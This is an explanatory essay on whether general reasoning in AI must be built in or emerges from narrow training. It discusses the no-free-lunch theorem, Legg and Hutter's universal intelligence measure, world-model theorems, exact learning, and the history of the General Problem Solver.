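# Must general reasoning be built into AI, or does it emerge from narrow training?

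## What the question is and what "narrow" and "general" mean

General reasoning in artificial intelligence (AI) is a system's ability to handle unfamiliar kinds of problems with little or no training on them. Researchers disagree about how a machine acquires this ability. Some hold that it requires *built-in generality*, meaning that designers must supply it through the system's structure, its training goal, the choice and order of its lessons, or hand-written knowledge. Others expect *emergent generality*, in which a system trains only to succeed at particular tasks and the ability to handle other tasks appears as a by-product. The debate intensified when language models, which developers train to continue a text, began to do many things that nobody had specifically trained them to do.

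The answer affects what forecasters should watch. If generality has to be built in, success at one more game or profession is weak evidence that a general reasoner is near. Stronger evidence would be a new design that learns unfamiliar work with little training, and such a design might arrive abruptly after years of separate specialized systems. If generality emerges, forecasters should track computing power, the quantity and variety of training data, and improvement on tasks that nobody trained for. In that case, the likely surprise is an ability that nobody intended and that perhaps nobody thought to test.

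Both views can explain why developers now train language models in purpose-made practice environments, where the models learn to use a spreadsheet, a web browser or an office chat program. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that these environments are a sign that a core learning algorithm is missing. A system with the true core of human learning, he argued, would not need a custom environment to master Excel. Patel was paraphrasing Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, though he was unsure that Sutton would put it that way. Amodei replied that Anthropic does not aim to cover every skill. It wants enough variety for skill to carry over to tasks outside the collection, as he thinks happened earlier with text. Since the existence of the environments can't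 settle this disagreement, better evidence would be how models perform on software for which nobody built an environment, and especially whether each new program takes less practice than the last.

### The basic terms

Nearly all the systems now in dispute are *neural networks*, layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by brain cells. Training adjusts the connections' strengths, or weights, when the network makes mistakes. The *architecture* is a system's fixed design, such as the layout of its network, as distinct from what it learns. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which has a mechanism for focusing on the most relevant parts of the input, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers.

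Training usually happens in stages. *Pretraining* comes first and is the largest. For a language model, it mostly means predicting the next piece of text across an enormous number of examples. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the pretrained model further on worked examples for it to imitate. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) rewards results, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, instead of providing examples to imitate. In *self-play*, a form of RL, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from larger models alone. Much of the current argument is therefore about whether rewarding a model for mathematics and programming improves its other abilities.

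*Transfer* is improvement on tasks outside the training, and *forgetting* is a loss of ability on such tasks. Emergent generality requires a lot of transfer. Few people would call a model a general reasoner just because training on algebra also improved its performance on geometry.

### What counts as general

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguished two approaches to AI in 2020. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task it will perform. He compared this to electricity, a general technology that engineers must still adapt to every use, and gave the game-playing agents of the time as examples. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can take on new tasks with little or no task-specific training because it draws on experience with other tasks. His examples were GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models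 that were trained to predict words but also did well at other language tasks.

Ngo regarded the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, since people can divide up tasks in many ways. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing itself, then played rival programs with other styles of play. Whether it generalised depends on whether playing itself and playing other programs count as one task or two. Even if they count as two, they are similar, and the interesting claims are about generalising between very different tasks.

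A related but more contentious proposed spectrum runs from memorising patterns to general intelligence. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a written debate, Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, disagreed over Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo saw a continuous path from memorising to general intelligence, because a system that has to store more and more patterns must begin to represent them abstractly. If he is right, more training of the same sort moves a system closer to general intelligence. But if memorising and reasoning are different in kind, that training could fail to produce reasoning, and someone would have to design the missing part.

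Definitions of generality also vary in what they measure. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes the common assumption that an AI system should perform well across a broad range of tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Morris and colleagues divided systems into narrow and general, with "general" covering abilities such as learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. Developers could raise a system's level by training it for one task after another, but it might still fail at a task it wasn't trained for.

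For that reason, it matters whether a definition is based on what a system can already do or what it can learn to do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind) this way. They favour definitions based on learning, partly because one can measure how fast a system adapts. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo described generality in three ways: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a task from a few demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months. He suggested that the three are linked because memorised rules of thumb are not enough for any of them.

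Sources apply the labels very differently. Goldfeder and colleagues treat AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as the archetype of a successful specialist. The safety report lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, among *general-purpose* systems because people can adapt such models to other jobs in biology. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) counts most of the large models behind today's chatbots as narrow, since a person must re-prompt or retrain them when circumstances change. It is fair to object that their apparent flexibility takes so much human work. But this definition of "narrow" depends on who does the adapting, so it can't help decide whether narrow *training* produces broad ability.

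### Three senses of "narrow"

"Narrow" can describe a system's objective, its data or its task. A *narrow objective* rewards one kind of success, such as winning a game or guessing the next word. *Narrow data* come from one domain, such as positions from a single game or stories from one genre of fiction. A *narrow task* is a restricted use of the finished system, however it was trained. A system can be narrow in one of these senses and very broad in another, and many arguments about generality go wrong by switching between them.

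"General" also has two meanings. A *general method* is a learning procedure that developers can apply to many tasks, though each system they train with it may do only one. A *general system* does many tasks itself.

The General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, was general in its makers' intention and in the form of its procedure, but its range of use was narrow because it solved only small puzzles. It did not learn from data, so the questions about objective and data do not apply to it.

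AlphaZero is a general method, but each agent it trains plays only one game. That agent's task is narrow, as are its objective (winning) and its data (its own games). DeepMind succeeded with the same procedure in chess, shogi and Go, which is evidence that the procedure works across games. It is not evidence that a network that has mastered chess has learned anything about Go, or about fields outside games, such as law.

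Language models are the example people most often cite for emergence, and they show most clearly that training can be narrow in one sense and broad in another. The pretraining objective is as narrow as AlphaZero's, but the data come from across the internet and include proofs, recipes, legal argument, computer code and many worked explanations of how to do things. When a model trained on all this turns out to be versatile, the versatility may owe more to the breadth of the data than to the narrow objective.

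Amodei lists a broad distribution of data separately from an objective that can keep scaling among the things he thinks determine progress. He told Patel that GPT-1 learned from a small and rather uniform body of literary text, which he remembered as fan fiction, and that doing better on that text did not carry over well to other kinds. By his account, generalisation began with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on pages linked from Reddit. Given a list of house sizes and prices, he recalled, a model would continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression that it had never seen in that exact form. This is one insider's memory, not a controlled comparison, and GPT-2 was also a much larger network, so the breadth of the data and the size of the model changed together. Still, the objective stayed the same while the results changed, which is hard to square with the idea that a narrow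 objective suffices on its own.

Amodei expects RL to develop the same way, with training moving from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. But these models have already been through broad pretraining. If rewarding such a model for solving equations makes it better at planning, the training may have taught it something new about planning, or it may have drawn out an ability the model already had from pretraining. Only the first would be strong evidence that narrow training creates generality.

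### Where designers can build generality in

The most literal way to build in reasoning is through the architecture. Designers can give a system separate modules for memory, planning or perception, or have it manipulate explicit symbols according to rules, as the General Problem Solver did. They can also add a search procedure. In the interview with Filan, Ngo gave the example of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good an action is by trying many possible continuations. He saw a case for building it in because it is very useful and he thought it would be hard for a network to learn something like it from scratch. But he doubted that explicit reasoning in general requires a new architecture. Much high-level human thought looked to him like pattern recognition, and reasoning may consist of recognising patterns of justification. He considered it a very open question how much structure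 to supply and how much to let the system learn.

Designers can also build something in through the training objective. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that predicting the next word is the best route to fast adaptation. They propose that systems instead predict a compact representation of a situation, leaving out unpredictable detail, and so acquire a "world model", an internal simulation they can use to plan. They concede that the choice of architecture is still an open research question. The choice of objective or architecture gives a learner an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit its data equally well. Every learner has one, so nobody in this debate proposes a learner with nothing built in.

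Developers can also build in generality, in a mild form, through the curriculum, which is the selection and order of what a system trains on. *On the Measure of a Model* mentions T0 and FLAN-T5, language models which their developers fine-tuned on varied instructions so that they would generalise across tasks. By the same standard, the web scrape behind GPT-2 was partly a curriculum, and so are the practice environments that Amodei defends. A developer who gathers broad data to get broad ability is aiming at generality, even if the training objective rewards only predicting the next word. The two positions therefore differ in degree, over how much designers must specify.

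Finally, people can give a system knowledge directly, as facts or rules. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish this from specialisation. They accept that with more computing power, a designer will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but they argue that the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

### The kinds of evidence

Formal arguments are precise but depend on their assumptions, and a theorem about all conceivable problems may reveal little about the structured ones people care about. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out that arguments from human intelligence rest on a sample of one, and that sample is ambiguous. Ngo stresses that evolution and childhood trained people on tasks quite unlike most adult work, which favours emergence. Amodei notes that the brain starts with regions already connected to particular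 inputs and outputs, whereas a language model starts from random weights. The brain's head start seems closer to building general reasoning in.

People have tried to design general systems, but the early ones had very little computing power, so a failure may reflect the machine as much as the idea. Games allow clean measurement, but they also offer fixed rules, an unambiguous score and unlimited practice, which running a company does not.

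Controlled training experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, since researchers can change one ingredient and hold the rest constant. But most of them start with a model already trained on a wide range of text, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Comparisons between specialised and general systems use finished products, which differ in size, data and supporting software all at once. Both kinds of study rely on test scores, and the safety report warns of contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions. This is especially damaging here because it makes memorisation look like general reasoning.

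Past forecasts show which expectations about AI proved correct, but they are few and often loosely worded. A forecaster can also be right about what systems will do but wrong about why.

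## Theoretical arguments for and against building generality in

The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Wolpert published in 1996, implies that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. It shows why every learner needs an inductive bias, but it doesn't settle the debate in favour of building generality in. People often conclude from it that each kind of problem needs a learner designed for it, which doesn't follow.

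### No free lunch

Three inputs, A, B and C, can each be labelled "yes" or "no", which gives eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and must guess the label of C.

Suppose a learner has seen that A and B are both "yes" and must guess C. Two labellings fit what it has seen, one in which C is "yes" and one in which C is "no", so either guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three combinations of labels for A and B, so any learner gets C right in four of the eight labellings, or 50%. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state the general version in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*: across all yes/no classification problems, every learner averages 50% on examples it hasn't seen.

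A preference for simple rules breaks the tie. "Everything is yes" is a shorter rule than "everything is yes except C", so a learner that prefers short rules guesses "yes". This helps only if the world tends to follow short rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the labelling without an exception is three times as likely as the one with it. Then, of two learners that saw the same data and differ only in their inductive bias, the one that prefers short rules is right 75% of the time and the one with the opposite preference is right 25% of the time.

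Goldblum and colleagues ask whether the world follows short rules. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all random data are incompressible. At most 1 in 512 random bit strings can be shortened by ten bits or more. But when they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image collections and tables, the labels shrank far too much to be random.

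Researchers also found that neural networks are biased towards simplicity. GPT-3 gave simple number sequences exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and even untrained language models with random weights had the same tendency. In another test, the researchers rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure to exploit.

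So a learner needs a bias, but one broad bias may work for many subjects. The theorem doesn't imply that designers must add a reasoning module or separate designs for law and chemistry. But the untrained networks got their simplicity bias from their design, since they hadn't learned anything yet. Reasoning that emerges from training always starts from something people built, even if they weren't trying to build reasoning.

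This is evidence of a general method, not of a general system, because a system can prefer simple patterns and still be far from able to plan a project or check a proof.

### A measure of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the preference for simplicity into a formal measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

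Here π is the agent, anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, receives those actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Σ adds up the results for all the environments in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

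The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight for each additional bit of complexity. If one environment took 10 bits to describe and another took 20, success in the first would count about a thousand times as much.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting with a common test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. People who answer 10 are relying on the simpler rule, and the test counts 10 as the intelligent answer.

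Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score on this measure. Chess is only one environment, and it has a small weight because it is fairly complex. Deep Blue gets little reward in any other environment. A crude program that records which actions led to rewards would score higher because it learns a little in many environments.

Legg and Hutter's measure scores only an agent's behaviour, so a hand-built reasoner and a trained network that behave the same way would get the same score. The measure therefore can't settle whether designers must build generality in. Legg and Hutter also describe the agent with the highest possible score, which they call AIXI. It considers every computable environment that might explain its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for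 every environment. One could still see it as a success for built-in generality, since its designers specified everything except the facts. But it shows that a short recipe for general intelligence exists only if computation is unlimited, which tells us little about machines with limited computing power.

There is also a technical objection that the length of a program depends on the computer language, or "reference machine", used to write it. Legg and Hutter reply that changing between reasonable machines adds only a small constant to the length. But Hibbard pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that with a suitably chosen machine, performance in any single environment can determine almost the whole score. If the machine gave chess an extremely short program, for example, Deep Blue would score very highly. One remedy is to require the smallest possible reference machine,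 but the measure would still include a judgement, made before any agent is tested, about which problems matter.

### The shared-core argument

The main theoretical argument for emergence is that general skills shared across tasks take up less of a network than a separate solution for each task. A network that must learn ten tasks could develop ten separate solvers, or a shared core of general skills with a small addition for each task. The following example uses invented numbers to compare how much of the network each solution takes up.

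Each separate solver takes 10 units, so ten of them take 100. The shared core takes 40 units plus 3 for each task, or 70 for ten tasks. For three tasks, the separate solvers take 30 units and the shared core takes 49. The shared core takes fewer units once there are at least six tasks.

| Number of tasks | Separate solvers (10 each) | Shared core (40, plus 3 each) | Shared core if tasks interfere (40, plus 7 each) |
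|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 49 | 61 |
| 6 | 60 | 58 | 82 |
| 10 | 100 | 70 | 110 |
| 14 | 140 | 82 | 138 |

If training works roughly this way, a system that learns a few tasks will develop a separate specialized skill for each, and general skills will appear once the tasks are varied enough, without anyone aiming for them. This would fit Amodei's recollection of GPT-2 and its broader data.

The argument depends on training favouring compact solutions. That isn't obvious, since training rewards correct answers and usually doesn't reward compactness. The best evidence for it here is the simplicity bias that Goldblum and colleagues found, but this evidence is indirect. They showed that networks are biased towards simple patterns in data, and a network could have that bias without using the same machinery for algebra and planning. A large network might also have 1,000 units to spare, in which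 case it could fit the ten solvers and would have little need to save space.

The order of learning could matter too. Training changes a network in small steps that each tend to improve its results. A separate solver for one task improves results as soon as it works, whereas a 40-unit core might not help much until most of it is in place. Training could therefore produce separate solvers even where the core would need fewer units in total.

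Goldfeder and colleagues raise another problem, *negative transfer*. Tasks can compete for the same part of a network or pull its weights in conflicting directions, so that learning one harms another. Some large models send each input to a specialised subset of their weights, and Goldfeder and colleagues take this as an admission by the designers that sharing everything works badly. The last column of the table shows the possible effect of interference. If it raises the units needed for each additional task from 3 to 7, the shared core needs more units than separate systems at ten tasks and needs fewer only from fourteen.

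A shared core might not exist for the tasks people care about. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an exploratory essay, contrasts two hypotheses. In the first, a single method works efficiently across real-world problems, so getting better at prediction in one field helps in many others. In the second, general intelligence is an ensemble of narrow methods, plus a way of choosing among them or producing new ones. If the second is right, each new field requires its own learning and progress is slower. But even under the second hypothesis, an ensemble that could quickly produce a good narrow method for any new problem would be a general reasoner, and its shared core would be the part that produces the methods.

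### The argument from human evolution

Humans seem to be an example of emergent generality. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet people can do physics, which no one designed them to do. In Ngo's account, evolution and childhood gave people skills such as rapid learning, movement and dealing with others, which carried over to adult work because they were general. He emphasises abstraction, the ability to extract what different situations have in common, so that people don't have to learn about each one separately. Language then lets them share what they find.

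I find it useful to separate two claims here.

The success of evolution is evidence that a narrow objective can lead to general ability. It is much weaker evidence that a simple learner becomes general just by practising tasks, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. In AI terms, evolution searched for a good architecture as well as training the system, and developers who can't run such a search may have to design some of the architecture themselves.

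Perhaps general intelligence also needed some peculiar feature of the ancestral environment, such as a social arms race in which people had to outwit each other. Ngo replies that developers could recreate most such features in artificial environments. This is plausible, but they would have to know which features to recreate, which moves his position towards building generality in. Because of a selection effect, our existence also doesn't tell us how often evolution produces general reasoners, since only a species that had become intelligent could ask how it happened.

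Evidence from the brain is mixed. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* points out that damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. These findings suggest that the brain is a collection of specialised parts. But in people born blind, the visual cortex handles other tasks, such as reading braille. The brain may have a fairly general way of learning that produces specialised parts, in which case both sides can cite it as evidence.

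### Whether humans are general at all

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the starting point of the evolution argument. They think humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival and don't notice what they are bad at. They argue that computers play chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

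One proposal is to replace AGI as the field's goal with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

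That answer is correct but only slightly weakens the idea of a general reasoner. Most possible problems are patternless, like most of the labellings in the no-free-lunch theorem, and nobody needs to solve them. The chess example shows that there is a low limit to how well humans can play chess, but also that a brain that evolved without chess can learn it, and the same brain could have learned law or carpentry instead. A system with that range would be general in the sense that matters to forecasters.

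Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be decisive if tasks had nothing in common, but in the shared-core example an additional task requires 3 units instead of 10 because most of the work is already done. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, so the disagreement is about how much structure useful tasks share. They also expect a specialist to usually beat a generalist at the specialist's own job, which could be true even if the generalist can do the job well.

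Their proposal is also less narrow than the word "specialization" suggests, because a machine that could quickly learn any useful task would satisfy most people's idea of general intelligence. The authors expect such a machine to need a variety of models arranged in a hierarchy, and in that respect they do favour building in more structure.

### Tasks with too little data

Ngo's other argument starts from jobs that would be very hard to train for directly, such as running a company. A chief executive sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the company's industry, size, culture, competitors and relations with government, and on how all of these will change over decades. Developers can't simulate all this as they can a board game. They also can't collect enough real examples, because there are very few chief executives and reinforcement learning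 often needs billions of steps even for much simpler tasks.

Ngo concludes that AI will master such jobs by generalising from other tasks with plentiful data. For instance, an agent might learn to follow instructions in a simulated world and acquire planning skills that it could adapt to a real company. But he expected training on specific tasks to achieve a lot in driving, and perhaps in most medical, legal and mathematical tasks, if developers could gather the right data.

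One objection is that a company could divide the job up, using one system to forecast sales, another to screen applicants and a third to draft speeches, with people or ordinary software coordinating them. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists in this way. Ngo would answer that the parts depend on the same broad context. A good hire for a firm that is about to be sued may be a bad hire for one that is expanding, so a hiring system needs to understand much of what a strategy system understands. The coordinator would then have to do the general reasoning.

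Data may also be less scarce than one would expect from the number of chief executives, because business histories, court records and company reports describe many decisions and their results. But most of these are other people's decisions in other circumstances, so using them well still requires generalisation.

The larger weakness of Ngo's argument is that it does not show where generality comes from. If a machine ever runs a company well, it will probably have generalised from other experience, which counts against pure specialisation. But it could have gained that ability as a by-product of varied training, or its designers could have built a learner that needs very few examples.

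### Why general agents need world models

Many researchers who want to build generality in think that an agent needs a world model to predict the results of its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from direct interaction with it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, in a certain setting, an agent with sufficiently general abilities must have a world model.

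The assumptions are fairly strict. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. It must also be competent at goals made up of a sequence of steps. Two numbers describe this competence. The *depth*, n, is the largest number of steps in a goal, and the *failure rate*, δ, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. With a failure rate of 0.1, it achieves every goal with at least 90% of the best agent's probability of success.

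The proof works by giving the agent a choice. Suppose someone wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. They give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can step left, press the button 100 times and have the door open at most 60 times, or it can step right, press it 100 times and have the door open more than 60 times. The agent can't change how often the button works, so a competent agent will choose the option more likely to succeed. If it steps right, the door probably opens more than 60% of the time. Repeating the test with different thresholds shows where the agent switches options, which gives an estimate of the probability.

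By asking such questions about every state and action, an observer can reconstruct the rules of the environment from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability of some outcome, the error in the estimate is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points at a goal depth of 101 and 2.4 points at 1,001. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. By contrast, an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Richens and colleagues prove that it can be impossible to infer anything about the environment's probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind.

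They also tried the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The researchers still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but offices and economies have far more than 20 states.

The theorem lends some support to emergence. The proof only requires an agent to be competent at a small set of simple goals, and such an agent contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how training on some tasks produces unexpected abilities at others. They suggest it could also explain human intelligence without a social arms race, since simple navigation tasks might have been enough if mistakes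 were fatal.

But the theorem doesn't show how the world model arises. It holds whatever the agent's training or architecture, so the model could be a separate module that a designer added or a pattern that training left in a network's weights. Richens and colleagues take the result as a reason to build world models explicitly, because if an agent must learn one anyway, designers might as well tackle the problem directly and gain a system that is easier to inspect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the distinction between built-in and emergent world models even less clear by describing how a single model can learn both to predict and to act.

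The theorem also assumes that the agent is already competent. It doesn't show that training on a few tasks will produce such an agent, or that the agent uses its implicit model to plan. The theorem covers generality across many goals in one environment, so an agent could meet its conditions in a warehouse and fail in a hospital. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect.

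Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, provided their failure rate is below one half. He also shows that agents competent at fewer goals still contain a world model. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, reach a similar result for partly hidden environments that an observer can restart. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses the unrealistic assumption that a general agent is reliable at every goal by replacing the guarantee about the whole environment with guarantees about the parts where the agent performs well. These extensions make it more likely that capable agents have world models, but they don't help decide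 whether anyone has to build those models in.

### Whether statistical training can produce sound deduction

A general reasoner should draw correct conclusions from rules it has never seen. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of training AI, *statistical learning*, can't be relied on to produce this ability because it aims for a low average error on examples like those in training. They say that deduction, where one false step can ruin a whole argument, calls for *exact learning*, which aims for a correct answer to every valid input, including rare ones.

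Two rules for comparing a pair of numbers show how a learner can be right almost all the time without having learned the correct rule. The first rule answers "yes" if the left number is greater than or equal to the right, and the second answers "yes" only if it is strictly greater. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. If each number has 20 binary digits and the examples are random, that happens about once in a million examples. A learner that picks the wrong rule will be right 99.9999% of the time and will probably see no evidence of its mistake. With fewer than about 524,000 random examples, any learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify one of the two rules. Adding a digit to each number doubles the number of examples required.

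This also weakens the shared-core argument. Both rules are about equally simple, so a preference for compact solutions doesn't help the learner choose between them.

György and colleagues also show that learners must rule out more alternatives to find the exact rule if they treat "yes" and "no" alike or have no preference about the order of their inputs. Many neural networks are impartial in this way. The flexibility that lets a learner handle many subjects can therefore make it slower to learn any one of them perfectly, which is an argument for building some structure in.

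They also trained a small language model on logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model is given the rule "if frail then grumpy" and the fact "frail", and must determine whether "grumpy" is true. The researchers generated puzzles by two methods and trained the model on puzzles from only one. When the training examples included the intermediate steps of reasoning, the model scored 100% on puzzles from the familiar method and 99.9% on those from the other. Without the steps, it did much worse. György and colleagues stress that 99.9% is not exact. If errors were independent, the chance of getting 1,000 such answers all right would be about 37%.

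Even so, the experiment supports learning at least as much as it counts against it. The researchers used a standard kind of architecture and built in a better curriculum. Once the model was shown the steps, it was nearly perfect on puzzles from an unfamiliar source. Better teaching would also help with the comparison of numbers, where a teacher can settle which of the two rules is correct by including one pair of equal numbers. The learner needs many examples because they are chosen at random. György and colleagues discuss such teaching at length. They think systems have to learn in order to cope with ordinary language, and they want researchers to change the goal of that learning rather than go back to hand-written logic.

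One could also combine a learned system with a formal one. A network can generate steps in a proof while a separate program rejects any invalid ones, so a bad step wastes time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion. This works well in games and formal mathematics. But a question in ordinary language must first be translated into symbols, and the translation can be wrong. György and colleagues cite a system that translated correctly 76% of the time on familiar material and 46% on unfamiliar material.

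György and colleagues also consider the reply that existing methods are working. Developers keep finding errors and adding training data to correct them, which may eventually produce systems reliable enough for almost any purpose. György and colleagues accept that it might, but they worry about powerful systems in which even a rare mistake could be catastrophic. Their concern is reasonable for a system that controls a power station, but it is a less persuasive reason to make error-free deduction a requirement for general intelligence. People often make errors in deduction and catch many of them by writing things down, checking their work and asking someone else. A machine could reason generally while making occasional mistakes, as long as it could find and correct enough of them.

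## The record of systems designed to reason generally

Researchers have tried to build general reasoning into machines since the 1950s. The two best-known attempts are the General Problem Solver (GPS), which had an all-purpose method and almost no knowledge, and Cyc, which had millions of facts and rules about the world, most of them written by hand. Neither became a general reasoner, but how much that counts against building in general reasoning depends on why they failed.

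### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began developing GPS in 1957, both to explore how problem-solving works and to simulate how people do it. In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963), Newell describes a core program that dealt only with "objects", which are situations such as an arrangement of puzzle pieces, and "operators", which are actions that turn one situation into another. For each kind of problem, a programmer had to write a separate "task environment" containing the operators, a routine for finding the differences between two objects, and a table of which operators reduce which differences.

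The core used *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks the most important difference and looks for an operator that reduces it. If something prevents it from using that operator, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, which it tackles in the same way. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) quotes an everyday example from Newell and Simon. A parent wants to get a child to nursery school, and a car would cover the distance. But the car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop.

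The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows the method in full. A small, a medium and a large disc are stacked in order of size on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the rightmost peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. Goldwater (2010) explains in *Models of Problem Solving* that the most important difference here is the largest disc out of place.

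| Move | Goal the program is working on | Obstacle | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the large disc to the right peg, which first requires moving the medium disc to the middle peg | The small disc is on top of the medium one | Small disc to right peg |
| 2 | Medium disc to middle peg | None | Medium disc to middle peg |
| 3 | Large disc to right peg | The small disc is on the right peg | Small disc to middle peg |
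| 4 | Large disc to right peg | None | Large disc to right peg |
| 5 | Medium disc to right peg | The small disc is on top of it | Small disc to left peg |
| 6 | Medium disc to right peg | None | Medium disc to right peg |
| 7 | Small disc to right peg | None | Small disc to right peg |

The three-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least seven moves to solve. The discs can be in 27 arrangements, and a program that tried moves at random could take a long time to reach the solution. Means-ends analysis avoids this by keeping a stack of unfinished goals and returning to each one when its obstacle is gone.

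The version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) that Newell documented in 1963 had only two complete task environments, one for symbolic logic and one for the river-crossing puzzle Missionaries and Cannibals. In one logic problem, it had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R", which means the same thing. By the end of the 1960s, George Ernst and Newell had extended GPS to eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi and simple integrals.

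### Why GPS did not get beyond puzzles

One problem was memory. The first version of GPS ran on a computer that stored 4,096 words, the units in which it held data. That computer's successor stored about 32,000, of which at most 16,000 were working space. Newell reports that each goal took up 100 to 150 words, so the working space could hold no more than about 160 goals at once, though GPS could move some to slower storage.

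More memory and speed alone would not have let GPS solve long problems, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. If five operators look useful at every step, there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. A computer a billion times faster could search only about 13 steps further in the same time. GPS could therefore solve long problems only if its table of differences ruled out nearly all the wrong choices.

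The table was a poor guide to problems in which the solver has to move away from the goal temporarily. In Missionaries and Cannibals, for example, people must cross a river in a small boat, and at one point two of them have to return to the starting bank. Any method based on reducing the distance from the goal would treat that as a step backwards.

GPS's programmers also did some of the reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi is nearly solved once someone has specified that the largest misplaced disc matters most, but a person has to discover this. Goldwater describes a study in which Anzai and Simon watched one woman attempt a five-disc version four times. At first she mostly avoided undoing her moves. By the third attempt she was setting subgoals, and in the fourth she treated whole piles of discs as units. The study followed only one person, but she progressed by learning a better way to see the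 problem, which GPS got from its programmers. How to describe a problem to GPS became a research question in itself, the subject of Ernst and Newell's *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967).

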